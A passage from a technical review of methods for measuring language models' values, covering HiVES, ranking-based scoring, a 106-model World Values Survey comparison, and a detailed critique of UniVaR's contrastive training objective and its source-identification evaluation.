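| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

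To turn rankings into scores, the researchers use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each text a hidden strength θ. When a judge compares two texts, the probability that text i comes out ahead of text j is:

P(i above j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j))

If text i's strength, θ_i, is 1 larger than the other text's, text i should win about 73% of the time. The researchers find the strengths that best explain all the comparisons and convert them to the scale from −10 to 10. To score a new chatbot answer, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, ranks it among five reference texts with known scores and repeats this three times with different references.

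The conversion may account for some of the smaller spread under ranking. It centres the strengths on their average and divides by the most extreme one, which leaves most texts near the middle, where their scores cannot differ much. The rate of sign flips does not depend on the width of the scale, so its fall from 48% to 29% is better evidence for ranking. Human judgments also support ranking. In a study with 25 evaluators, the database's scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for four models that rated the texts directly.

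Still, 29% is a high rate of disagreement about whether a text supports or opposes a value, which is a basic question. It also raises doubts about HiVES's direction labels, since they too depend on language models' judgments. A wrong direction turns a text's true positives into mismatches at every level of the hierarchy. Voting by seven models should remove some of these errors, but not those that most of the models share.

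### Putting the named values to use

Steering is one way to test the named scales. Kim and colleagues gave ten chatbots 500 prompts and told them to act as someone who strongly or slightly values or rejects one of 32 things. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most, and their scores for benevolence and universalism fell sharply when they were told to reject those values. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 barely moved on such values. In one published example, Claude declined to play a person who rejects the well-being of loved ones.

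These results support the ranking method more than they support HiVES, because the scores don't use its embeddings. The test is also fairly easy, because a chatbot playing a selfish person tends to say outright that other people's welfare is not its priority. In ordinary advice, a value may show only in what the chatbot recommends.

The same set-up allowed a partial test of the hierarchy. When the researchers told models to reject both parts of benevolence, caring and dependability, the average benevolence score was −3.7, close to the −3.3 they got by telling models to reject benevolence itself. For conformity, however, telling models to reject the value itself left the score at 4.7, while telling them to reject its two parts, which concern rules and relations with other people, brought it down to −1.7. Models can thus respond differently to a category and to its parts, even when a theory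 groups them together.

HiVES contributes to an experiment on OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion-poll questions with answers broken down by demographic group. The researchers used 5% of the data to build value profiles for 22 groups. They scored each answer for each value, then weighted the scores by how close the answer was to the value in HiVES's space. A chatbot received each group's profile and predicted the group's most common answer to other questions.

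| Model | Group name only | Profile of duties | Profile of Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32B) | 56.5% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 53.2% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4 (32B) | 57.5% | 59.4% | 58.2% |

Average gains range from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose much more for some attributes, such as religion, where Phi-4 went from 44.5% to 58.9%. It fell for others, such as education, where GLM-4 went from 59.0% to 57.6% with the Schwartz profile. The comparison favors the profiles because they contain information from the group's real answers, while the baseline prompt contains only the group's name. The gains suggest that the profiles contain useful information, but HiVES supplies only the weights, so its contribution to the improvement is unclear.

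### 106 models on Schwartz's axes

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues used named axes to compare language models with people on a much larger scale. They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 versions that described different economic pressures, social norms, risks and positions in a hierarchy. About 95,000 people had answered the survey, so the researchers could convert the models' and people's answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and measure the distances between them.

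The reported average distance between people is 0.527. Among the closed models in the main table, distances from the human average range from 0.536 for Doubao 1.5 to 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table's ten open models average 0.752, and two of them, both from Tencent's Hunyuan family, are closer than 0.527. Most models also vary less than people do. However, the human respondents did not face the added situations, which may account for some of the difference.

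Zhang and colleagues also sorted the human respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 closed models in the table are closest to the rarest type, which covers 10.5% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. But none of the 12 has power among its three highest values. The nearest human type can therefore mislead readers about a model, and they can see this only because the axes have names.

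The names of the axes are only as reliable as the labels behind them. Five language models labeled each survey question with the values it measures. For the question of how important friends are in a person's life, all five gave the labels stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which concerns people one is close to, seems a more natural choice. Zhang and colleagues treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but it means that a model gets the top score for stimulation on that question if its answer is that friends are very important. The same labels apply to people and models, so a large distance still reflects real differences in their answers, but it is much less certain that "stimulation" is the right name for those differences.

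### What a theory leaves out, and who applies it

The friends question illustrates one of the main objections to theory-defined spaces, which is that the leanings of the language models used for labeling may affect the labels. Researchers use these models because they need labels for far more texts than people can read. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped to label the questions and were also among the models studied. In VALUEFLOW, Gemma 3 judged the steering experiment in which it took part.

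Neither study shows that a labeller's values caused a particular error. The friends label may come from a misunderstanding of Schwartz's categories. But a panel protects only against errors that its members do not share, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models' values are more alike than people's. Independent human labels for a random sample of texts would give a better idea of the problem than agreement among models.

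UniVaR doesn't use value labels, though it too relies on language models to write its questions. Its errors are harder to find because it has no labels to show why two sources lie far apart. In a labelled space, a reader can at least look at the friends question and object.

The other main objection is that fixed axes cannot show a value that the theory omits. If a chatbot's habit of leaving decisions to the user reflects a value, it might be respect for self-direction, conformity to its developer's rules, or something that matters mainly for a system that talks to millions of people. HiVES's labellers would have to fit the habit into an existing category or choose Neutral, and a text labelled Neutral from the start gets no value label. The procedure can therefore filter out the texts that would show a gap in the theory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scales designed for people may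 miss values specific to language models.

The choice of theory can also affect practical results. Ye and colleagues compared several value systems across 17 language models and found that Hofstede's dimensions predicted the models' safety scores better than Schwartz's values did. UniVaR's survey-based questions limit it too, but its encoder can use features of the answers that are not part of any theory.

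Kim and colleagues respond to the problem by adding theories. Besides the four in HiVES, they tried Buddhist ethics. They collected posts from a Buddhism forum on Reddit and used a language model to help extract values such as mindfulness and non-attachment. Chatbots shifted in the expected direction when told to hold or reject these values. But the extension covers only the database of scored texts, and its categories are limited to the values the language model helped extract from English-speaking forum users' posts.

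## Does the training objective keep values and discard the rest?

Unlike HiVES, UniVaR has no value labels, so its training objective has to make the encoder keep what an answer reveals about values and drop everything else. Cahyawijaya and colleagues state this aim as a formula that includes a penalty for information unrelated to values. They then replace it with a second formula that doesn't mention values, and train the encoder with a loss that approximates the second formula and lacks the penalty.

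### A goal that a constant can reach

The stated goal is to find the embedding Z that maximises

I(ϑ_value; Z) − H(Z)

The first term is the information that the embedding holds about the factors behind a model's values. The second subtracts the embedding's total entropy, which penalizes every bit it holds. Cahyawijaya and colleagues take this idea from the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation keeps the information in an input about a target and discards the rest. The usual form of the bottleneck subtracts β × I(X; Z), where X is the input, Z is the embedding and β sets the penalty per bit. An encoder always gives the same text the same embedding, so for discrete embeddings I(X; Z) equals H(Z), and UniVaR's goal is the bottleneck with β = 1.

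That price is too high. Writing V for ϑ_value and expanding the mutual information gives

I(V; Z) − H(Z) = [H(Z) − H(Z | V)] − H(Z) = −H(Z | V)

The two H(Z) terms cancel, so the score depends only on H(Z | V), which measures how much the embedding varies among answers that express the same values. H(Z | V) is never negative for a discrete embedding, so the highest possible score is 0. An embedding that represents values perfectly gets this score, but so does one that assigns the same vector to every text.

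Suppose again that a model is equally likely to be community-first or self-first, and that a coin toss decides whether its answers are long or short. All figures in the table are in bits.

| What the embedding records | I(V; Z) | H(Z) | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value profile | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The value profile and the length | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |

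With β = 1, the objective penalises the bit about length, as intended. But a bit about values both adds and subtracts one point, so it leaves the score unchanged. A useless constant embedding therefore scores the same as the perfect embedding, and higher than one that has all the information about values plus one extra bit.

UniVaR's embeddings are continuous, so their entropy depends on their scale. Halving every coordinate of a 768-dimensional embedding lowers its entropy by 768 bits without changing its information about values. Unless something fixes the scale, an encoder could raise its score without limit by shrinking the embeddings.

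One of the papers that Cahyawijaya and colleagues cite for their goal includes a condition that would fix the problem. In *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020) also minimise H(Z | T), where T is the information a task requires, but only among embeddings that maximise I(Z; T). This condition rules out the constant in the table, and compression then favours the first embedding over the third. UniVaR's goal amounts to the same minimisation without the condition.

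A smaller penalty for each bit also works, since the perfect embedding scores highest of the three for any β between 0 and 1. Tsai and colleagues used a weighted sum in their experiments because gradient-based training could not enforce the strict condition. The results were sensitive to the weight and best when the compression loss was about a tenth the size of the main loss.

The flaw in the formula for the stated goal doesn't affect the trained encoder, because training never uses that formula. But the formula contains UniVaR's only explicit penalty for information unrelated to values, and the next step drops that penalty.

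### From values to agreement between views

Nobody can compute I(V; Z) directly, because a model's values are hidden. The researchers instead train the encoder to maximise

I(Z₁; Z₂)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the embeddings of two views from the same source. In the April 2024 version of the paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compare the views to photographs of one face from several angles. The source's values influence both views, so an encoder that keeps whatever connects the views should keep the values.

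In the same version, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explained why the encoder should discard style. Suppose a model answers two dilemmas like the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. If the model judges by consequences in one answer, it will probably do so in the other. They argued that the wording of the two answers would be independent, so the encoder would drop it.

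This argument holds only if the source is already known. If we know that SOLAR wrote both answers, the wording of one may tell us nothing more about the wording of the other. But the encoder is not given the source, so a stock phrase that SOLAR often uses can link the two views just as its values do.

Longer views strengthen this connection. Suppose one source opens 80% of its answers with a stock phrase, another opens 20% with it, and each source is equally likely. With one answer per view, knowing whether the answer in one view opens with the phrase gives about 0.10 bits of information about whether the answer in the other does. With five answers per view, knowing whether most answers in one view open with the phrase gives about 0.50 bits about whether most in the other do. Adding answers to each view therefore makes both values and stylistic habits easier to detect.

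The published paper no longer makes the claim about independent wording. There, Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder will keep some superfluous information, meaning anything the views share that has nothing to do with values. With X₁ and X₂ for the texts of the two views, what they share splits into two parts:

I(X₁; X₂) = [I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | V)] + I(X₁; X₂ | V)

Only the part in brackets relates to values, but maximising the sum rewards the last term equally. The researchers therefore try to make the last term small before training by translating all the answers into English and paraphrasing the questions.

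### The loss on a small batch

Mutual information between long vectors is hard to compute, so training uses the InfoNCE loss. For a batch of B pairs of views, the loss is

L = −(1/B) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between the first view of pair i and the second view of pair j, divided by the temperature. The fraction is the share of the total weight that goes to the correct partner. Here is an invented batch of three pairs, with a temperature of 0.1:

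| First view from | Similarity to ChatGLM's second view | Similarity to Aya's second view | Similarity to SOLAR's second view | Weight on the partner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM (Chinese) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.17 |
| Aya (English) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 71% | 0.35 |
| SOLAR (English) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 49% | 0.72 |

The average loss is 0.41. SOLAR's first view contributes the most because it is as similar to Aya's second view as to SOLAR's second view. Training lowers the loss by moving SOLAR's two views closer together or by moving SOLAR's views away from Aya's.

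The loss also provides a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(Z₁; Z₂) ≥ log B − L

If the loss also averaged 0.41 over many such batches, the views would share at least ln 3 − 0.41 = 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69 nats of information. A constant embedding would give each of the three candidates equal weight, so the loss would be 1.10 and the bound would be zero. InfoNCE therefore penalises a constant embedding, which the stated goal does not.

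However, UniVaR's InfoNCE loss does not penalise extra information. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) explains that the numerator of InfoNCE pulls paired embeddings together, while the denominator spreads all the embeddings out, which in large batches approximates maximising their entropy. UniVaR's loss therefore in effect adds the entropy term, H(Z), that its stated goal subtracts.

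Maximising entropy prevents collapse without necessarily filling the embedding with noise. InfoNCE penalises features that vary at random between two views of a source, because they make the views' embeddings less similar. This penalty does not apply to features that stay constant within a source, whether they are values or punctuation habits.

### What the views share runs through the source

Suppose that training picks a source at random and then draws the questions for each of its two views independently. Once the source S is known, the views have nothing further in common. One view can help to predict the other only through what it reveals about the source, which sets a limit:

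I(Z₁; Z₂) ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ H(S) ≤ ln 42 ≈ 3.74 nats

An embedding that perfectly identifies which of the 42 training sources it came from carries all the information about the source, so no embedding can do better on UniVaR's objective. An encoder could recognise ChatGLM in Chinese by the attitude to duty in its answers, by an opening it often uses or by errors left over from translation. In the photograph analogy, if each person wears their own hat in every picture, hats identify people as well as faces do.

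How much of the 3.74 nats concerns values depends on how the sources differ. UniVaR's designers assume that each source has one set of values, so the source's identity determines V, and

H(S) = H(V) + H(S | V)

In an extreme case, 21 sources are community-first and 21 are self-first, with no other differences in values. Then H(V) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and H(S | V) is ln 21, or 3.04 nats. About 81% of the information that the objective rewards would distinguish between sources with identical values.

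Even if every source had a unique set of values, so that H(S | V) was zero and formally no superfluous information remained, this would not show that the encoder had learned values. Style could still identify every source, so an encoder that used only style would reach the same 3.74 nats as one that used only values. Distinguishing the two would require a new model, such as one with ChatGLM's values and SOLAR's phrasing. The encoder that used values would place it near ChatGLM, while the one that used style would place it near SOLAR.

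The objective also limits which values the encoder learns. If all 42 sources oppose cruelty equally, that value doesn't help tell them apart, so training doesn't reward the encoder for representing it. This may not matter when comparing these sources, since they don't differ on that value. It matters more for a newer model that lacks the shared value, because the encoder hasn't been trained to recognise its absence.

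The training objective may also discard exceptions within a source. A source that usually puts duty first might recommend leisure in an answer about holidays. That recommendation expresses a value, but it makes the answer harder to match with others from the same source. *Modeling Multiple Views via Implicitly Preserving Global Consistency and Local Complementarity* (2022) describes this as a general weakness of methods that keep only what views share, because they have no term for relevant information found in a single view. HiVES avoids this weakness because each of its labels belongs to a particular text.

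The limit of 3.74 nats depends on how training draws the questions. If both views of a pair answered the same questions while other pairs answered different ones, the encoder could match views by topic, and the views could share information beyond the source's identity. If every source in a batch answered the same questions, topic would not help, and the encoder would have to compare how the sources answered.

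Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not describe how their training scripts draw batches or questions, either in the paper's training details or in the README released with their code. The closest description is in the paper's April 2024 version, where they form views from different subsets of a source's question-answer pairs. If the subsets are random, the assumption of independence is a good approximation, because two views of five pairs each would have only about a 0.6% chance of sharing a question, even counting paraphrases as the same question.

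### Same values, pushed apart

Machine-learning researchers use the term false negatives for mismatches that should count as matches, such as two views from the same source. With 64 pairs drawn evenly from 42 sources, each pair has 63/42 = 1.5 false negatives on average, and about 78% of pairs have at least one.

A perfect source detector cannot distinguish the true partner from a false negative, so its average loss cannot fall below about 0.79 nats. The bound would then guarantee about 3.4 of the possible 3.74 nats. False negatives also add noise to training, but the ideal encoder is still a source detector, because views from the same source serve equally often as partners and as mismatches for one another. The researchers know where each view came from, so they can easily remove these errors by leaving views from the same source out of the denominator. The Twinkle training library already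 has a similar option, described in its *InfoNCE Loss* documentation, that masks suspected false negatives.

Different sources with the same values are a more serious problem. In the example with two value profiles, about half of the other 63 second views express the same values as the pair. An ideal value encoder would give those views the same embedding as the true partner, so its loss would be about 3.47 nats. That is much closer to the 4.16 nats of a constant embedding than to the 0.79 nats of a source detector. Training that started from the ideal value encoder would therefore move away from it. Masking by source would not help, because these views come from different sources. Masking by values would require knowing which sources share values, which is what UniVaR is supposed to discover.

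Real sources surely differ in more than one value, so the true gap is smaller than in this example. The gap is probably widest for closely related models such as Mixtral and Nous Hermes Mixtral.

Such near-matches may strongly influence training. In *HOBIT*, Dutta, Nagalapatti and Prabhu explain that InfoNCE depends on hard negatives, which are mismatches that the encoder can easily confuse with the true partner. Without them, learning soon stalls, so they reorder the training examples at every epoch to put better negatives in each batch. Applying this directly to UniVaR could make the encoder rely more on style, because the hardest negatives would often be sources with similar values, which are easiest to tell apart by style.

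Better negatives would be similar in style but different in values. For example, researchers could instruct one chatbot to put duty first in some answers and leisure first in others, and treat the two sets as mismatches. Matched pairs could then be answers from different chatbots given the same instruction. The steered chatbots in Kim and colleagues' experiments could supply such answers. A chatbot's style may change when it plays a role, and the values it expresses in that role are not the same as its ordinary values. Even so, a chatbot's phrasing would no longer be a reliable way to identify the matching answer.

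### What the theorems guarantee

Several theorems explain why contrastive learning works, but their assumptions fit UniVaR poorly. Tsai and colleagues assume that either view alone contains nearly all the information the task requires. For UniVaR this means

I(V; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(V; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

for some small ε, so a second view would add almost nothing about values once the first is known. Under this assumption, they prove that an encoder which maximises the information shared between views loses at most ε of the relevant information.

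The April 2024 version of the UniVaR paper defines a set of questions as sufficient when no further question would add information about values. Five questions are unlikely to meet that standard, because their answers can address only a few of the 87 reference values. The answers may show a broad leaning, such as putting the group first, but they probably won't show an attitude to religious duty if all five concern work.

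Tsai and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even the most compressed embedding that keeps everything the views share must also keep the superfluous part. For UniVaR, this part is I(X₁; X₂ | V), which would be zero if the views had nothing in common apart from values. Tsai and colleagues report that earlier researchers considered this kind of assumption too strong to hold in practice, but UniVaR needs it to be at least roughly true for its embeddings to exclude style.

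One of their experiments, on handwritten characters each drawn by 20 people, shows how to choose pairs that remove style. They paired a drawing with another of the same character, usually by a different person, and then shifted or rotated the second. The drawing style usually differed within a pair, so encoding it did little to help the encoder match the two drawings. UniVaR's pairs are more like two different characters drawn by the same person, which would train an encoder to recognise handwriting.

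Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a stronger result for observations whose hidden causes divide into content, which is the same in both views, and style, which can change. An encoder that aligns the views and maximises entropy recovers all of the content, up to a reversible transformation, and none of the style. The proof requires that content and style combine smoothly and reversibly into the observation, that every style variable has some chance of changing between views, and that the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the content.

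UniVaR does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Text is discrete, and nobody knows how many value factors there are, so the 768 dimensions can match their number only by accident. The condition on style matters most. A source's lasting habits of phrasing do not change between its views, so by the theorem's definition they are content, just as its values are. The theorem therefore supports the claim that UniVaR isolates what is constant in a source, but it provides no way to separate values from the other constant features.

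In practice, a constant feature can displace the one that researchers want. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on computer-generated images of seven classes of object, including teapots, cows and horses. When they made the two views by cropping small parts of an image, a classifier could recover the background colour from the embedding almost perfectly (a score of 1.00), but the object's class no better than chance (0.14). When they also distorted the colours, the score fell to 0.02 for background colour and rose to 1.00 for class.

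The object's class was the same in both views throughout. The encoder probably ignored it at first because matching background colours was easier. If stock phrases are easier to match than attitudes to duty, UniVaR's encoder could likewise learn less about duty than its training data allows.

In another of their experiments, on simulated data, the embedding hardly predicted style (0.06) when content and style were unrelated. When content partly determined style, the score rose to 0.80, although the encoder still recovered the content almost perfectly. The score probably rose because content itself then helps to predict style. Likewise, if community-first models tend to write longer answers, even a perfect value embedding will help to predict length. Traces of style in UniVaR's embeddings are therefore not enough to show that the encoder uses style instead of values.

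Some design choices may still favour values. The questions ask for choices between competing goods, so the sources' answers often differ in what they recommend, which gives the encoder a useful signal. Training also starts from Nomic Embed, which already groups texts by meaning, and a single pass through the data may adjust its existing features more than it creates detectors for punctuation. These are reasons to expect the encoder to learn something about values, but the objective does not guarantee it.

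### How much information, and about what?

A low InfoNCE loss is a limited measure of how successful the training was. With 64 pairs per batch, the lower bound it gives on the information shared by the views cannot exceed ln 64, or 4.16 nats, however much they actually share. Other methods face a similar limit. McAllester (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the data, no high-confidence lower bound from N samples can grow faster than in proportion to ln N.

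This limit hardly affects UniVaR, because its 42 sources already cap the shared information at 3.74 nats. Even the April 2024 version's batch size of 48 would have allowed a bound of 3.87 nats. A more precise estimate would not answer the main question, because 3.4 nats could be mostly values or mostly style.

Measuring information about values requires a target outside the training objective, such as what someone chooses or how they rate something new. In research on human raters, for example, researchers used examples of each person's ratings to produce a value profile, a written description of the values that seemed to lie behind them. They gave the profile to a language model, which predicted the person's other ratings, and measured how much the profile improved the predictions. The original examples held the most useful information, followed by the profiles and then demographic details.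 The profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the examples. When the researchers changed the meaning of a profile, the predictions changed to match.

This method rewards recognising a person only when that helps to predict what the person will do. A profile that described only someone's punctuation would probably score close to zero. A profile could also improve predictions by recording that a person gives low scores to everything, so the measure does not test values alone. But readers can see such a remark in a written profile and discount it, which they cannot do with a list of 768 numbers.

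A similar test of UniVaR would use a model's embedding to predict which option the model chooses in new dilemmas. The test would need models that were absent from training. If a source was in the training data, an embedding that contained only its identity could predict its choices just as well, because the predictor could learn from past answers how that source tends to choose.

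## What the source-identification test shows

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested UniVaR by giving a classifier the embedding of one question and its answer, both in English, and having it name the model that wrote the answer and the language the model had used. If ChatGPT answered in Chinese and the researchers translated the answer, only "ChatGPT in Chinese" counted as correct. They call this task value identification because they assume that each combination of model and language has its own values. They did not test whether UniVaR can predict a model's choices.

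### Questions from four value datasets

The test questions draw on four datasets. PVQ-RR is the revised version of Schwartz's questionnaire on personal values, and GLOBE is a survey of culture in societies and organisations. The other two are the World Values Survey and ValuePrism, a large collection of situations with the values, rights and duties relevant to each.

Most of these items are not questions that someone would put to a chatbot, so the researchers had Mixtral write new ones. Mixtral worked from the situations in PVQ-RR and ValuePrism, and from the sentence and two opposing values in each GLOBE item. The researchers left World Values Survey items that were already questions unchanged. The final questions include whether to ignore a friend for a month over an unintended hurt and how important ambition is in life.

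All 15 models, including the eight whose answers had been used to train the encoder, answered in the languages they support. The researchers then translated all the answers into English, as they had for training.

### Why the gap depends on the classifier

The researchers froze each encoder and ran two simple classifiers on its embeddings. The k-nearest-neighbour test finds the 50 labelled answers closest to a new one and picks the most common source among them. The linear probe learns a separate weight for each coordinate for each source, and ranks the sources by their weighted sums. The probe can therefore ignore coordinates that track the topic and amplify weak ones that track the source.

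| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Probe, first guess | Probe, within five | Probe, within ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Nomic Embed v1 | 1.0% | 7.1% | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| BERT | 1.8% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 42.2% |
| LaBSE | 4.0% | 11.8% | 32.2% | 47.5% |
| UniVaR (λ = 1) | 18.7% | 17.4% | 42.9% | 58.0% |
| UniVaR (λ = 5) | 20.4% | 18.7% | 45.8% | 61.7% |
| UniVaR (λ = 20) | 20.0% | 17.8% | 44.7% | 60.4% |
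| UniVaR (λ = 80) | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.5% | 57.2% |

When the source is predicted from nearest neighbours, UniVaR is correct about 26 times as often as random guessing and five times as often as LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder and the best baseline. UniVaR's lead over LaBSE is smaller with the linear probe. Its first guess is correct 1.6 times as often, and its first ten guesses include the correct source 1.3 times as often.

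The baselines do much better with the probe than with the neighbour vote because their embeddings contain information about the source that has little effect on distance. General-purpose encoders group answers mainly by topic. More than 100 sources answered each widely translated question, none more than once, so 50 neighbours on one topic may come from nearly 50 different sources, and a vote among them is close to useless. The probe can discount the topic and use the information about the source.

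Nomic Embed is the most useful comparison because UniVaR started from it and has the same size and design. Training on sources multiplied nearest-neighbour accuracy by about 20, but raised the probe's accuracy within ten guesses only from 33.3% to 61.7%. Nomic Embed therefore already contained much of the information about sources, and the training made that information dominate the distances between embeddings. UniVaR scores slightly higher by plain distance than with the probe, as expected from a loss that rewards matching views by source.

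The probe may also understate the baselines' performance. Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained it at the same learning rate for 20 passes through the data with every encoder. A linear classifier learns more slowly from embeddings with small coordinates, so tuning the probe separately for each encoder might narrow the gap further.

### Question sets and view sizes

UniVaR's lead holds on all four question sets.

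| Question set | UniVaR, neighbours | LaBSE, neighbours | UniVaR, probe | LaBSE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 21.1% | 2.4% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| PVQ-RR | 17.5% | 6.0% | 16.3% | 11.6% |
| GLOBE | 21.3% | 3.6% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| ValuePrism | 21.5% | 4.1% | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The World Values Survey is also one of the sources of the 87 training values, and the training questions covered the Schwartz values that PVQ-RR measures. GLOBE and ValuePrism overlap less with the training data, according to Cahyawijaya and colleagues, yet UniVaR does at least as well on them, so familiarity with the values doesn't seem to have inflated the result. The researchers conclude that UniVaR generalises to unseen questions and values. Habits of phrasing would also carry over from one questionnaire to another, so they could explain the similar scores too.

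The view size, λ, makes little difference. The encoder with λ = 5 has the highest accuracy, but its nearest-neighbour score is only 2.4 percentage points above the worst encoder's. On F1, which also penalises a classifier for naming some sources too often, λ = 20 does slightly better than λ = 5, at 17.2% against 16.8%. The researchers give one score per setting, with no repeated training runs, so the order of these two may be due to chance.

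Each test uses a single question-answer pair, which puts large view sizes at a disadvantage. If every size up to λ is equally likely, one view in five contains a single pair when λ is 5, but only one in 80 does when λ is 80. A test on sets of answers might favour a larger λ and would be closer to how researchers compare whole models.

### What one average can hide

The published average of 20.4% over 127 sources combines the 42 that the encoder learned to separate with sources from seven models it had never seen. Cahyawijaya and colleagues don't report the two groups separately. If the classifier recognised half of the answers from each training source, it would need to recognise only 5.7% of the answers from each of the others to reach that average. UniVaR's F1 of 16.8% is below its accuracy, which suggests that the classifier assigns too many answers to some sources, but the F1 doesn't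 show which ones.

The average also mixes recognising the language with recognising the model. If an encoder always identified the original language but contained no information about the model, a classifier would have to guess among the models that answer in that language. With nine models, for example, it would be right one time in nine for each, so the accuracies for that language would add up to 1. Averaged over 127 sources in 25 languages, its accuracy would be 25/127, or 19.7%, almost the same as UniVaR's.

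UniVaR can't be exactly that encoder. Only English has more than ten sources in the published list of models, so an encoder that identified the language perfectly would place the right source among its first ten guesses about 96% of the time. UniVaR does so 61.7% of the time, which suggests that it captures partial information about both the language and the model. Separate scores for the two would show how much it captures about each. They would also help to interpret the result, because differences between languages may reflect different values or merely different traces of translation.

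### The control with ordinary questions

To check whether UniVaR identifies sources by style, Cahyawijaya and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbour test on questions from LIMA, a collection of ordinary instructions for chatbots. Such questions, like a request for a Python implementation of a string-search algorithm, should not bring out values, so an embedding that captures only values should not reveal the source.

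UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6% at every view size. The baselines scored between 2.6% and 6.6%, and UniVaR was just below the lowest of them. The researchers call the fall "clear evidence" that UniVaR captures little besides values. The *NAACL 2025 UniVaR Poster* (2025) describes the embeddings as "value-relevant with minimal superfluity".

The control rules out a simple version of the style explanation. The baselines averaged 4.3% on LIMA and 2.0% on the value questions, so ordinary answers contain traces of their source that an encoder can detect. If UniVaR's 20.4% came from habits found in everything a model writes, such as frequent numbered lists, it should have identified the source of more LIMA answers. Its training apparently made it less sensitive to such traces than the Nomic encoder it started from.

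But the encoder had also never seen such questions in training. It learned to tell sources apart by training on some 900,000 pairs, nearly all involving requests for advice or an opinion. It could have learned to recognise habits that appear only in advice, such as telling the user to consult a professional or saying that an AI cannot give personal recommendations. Those habits would not help it recognise which source wrote a Python function, so an encoder that relied on them would show the same fall from 20% to 2.6% as one that relied on values.

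The two explanations predict different results for advice on matters where values hardly count. Researchers could ask every model whether to sear fish in a cast-iron pan or a steel one, in the same "should I" form as the test questions. If UniVaR identifies the source of those answers about as well as before, it is using the style of advice. If its accuracy falls sharply, the case for values becomes much stronger. CAiRE has released the encoder, so researchers would only need to collect new answers.

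Another control would be to train a second encoder by the same method, but only on practical questions, such as those about cooking or computer code. If it correctly identified the sources of new practical answers 20% of the time, that would show that a high score on the task does not require encoding values. If its accuracy fell on value questions, as UniVaR's did on LIMA, that would suggest that each encoder recognises sources only on the kind of question it was trained on.

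### A score with no value labels

The main problem with the test is that an embedding can score well without capturing values. Like the training loss, the test rewards recognising the source by any means, including its favourite phrases.

An encoder that represented values perfectly might get a low score. If the 127 sources shared 25 value profiles, with about five sources to each, the encoder would find the right profile every time, but a classifier could only guess among the sources that hold it and would be right about 20% of the time. An encoder that detected characteristic phrases could easily score higher. Unless researchers know how many distinct profiles there are, they can't tell what score a good value encoder should get, and a rise from 20% to 30% could come from better detection of values or of other differences between sources, such as phrasing.

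The answers that Cahyawijaya and colleagues publish show that values and style can vary together. Asked whether to give all one's money to a noble cause, SeaLLM in English praises the gesture and suggests considering it. ChatGLM in Chinese calls it a personal choice and lists points to consider, starting with a financial safety net. The researchers reasonably describe the contrast as social responsibility against personal security. But one answer is also a short paragraph and the other a numbered list, so either the values or the format could help a classifier tell the sources apart.

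Other test questions leave little room for values to differ. One is whether to kill everyone within a mile to save a thousand babies, "or is there a more ethical solution". Both published answers recommend looking for another solution, and almost any chatbot would do the same. As a further control, researchers could select such questions on which all sources make the same recommendation. If UniVaR still identified the source well, it would have to be using something other than the recommendation. It might be using the reasons given, which can also express values, so human judges would need to check that those agreed too.

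### A later system with a higher score

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the UniVaR data and identification task to test *CALM*, a system meant to make language models more aware of culture. CALM has 32.9 billion parameters, 240 times as many as UniVaR. It scored 23.9% with nearest neighbours. With a linear probe, it scored 23.0% on the first guess and 65.4% within ten guesses.

Shen and colleagues probably copied the original UniVaR scores instead of retesting the encoder, since the scores they list match the original ones to the second decimal place. CALM's nearest-neighbour scores on the four question sets average 22.6%, not the reported 23.9%, and its probe scores average 20.9%, not the reported 23.0%. UniVaR's reported averages match its breakdown exactly. CALM's nearest-neighbour lead over UniVaR may therefore be 2.2 percentage points instead of 3.5.

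Shen and colleagues designed part of CALM to capture tone, formality and indirectness, which they regard as signals of culture. CALM did better on the value identification task than a system meant to exclude style, and they take this as a sign that CALM separates values from other factors. CALM's size may explain the difference, but the result shows why a higher score can't be taken to mean a better representation of values.

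Kim and colleagues also ran UniVaR to compare it with HiVES, but they tested it on short texts with value labels, not on source identification. No independent group seems to have published a retest of UniVaR on source identification.

### Changing the values on purpose

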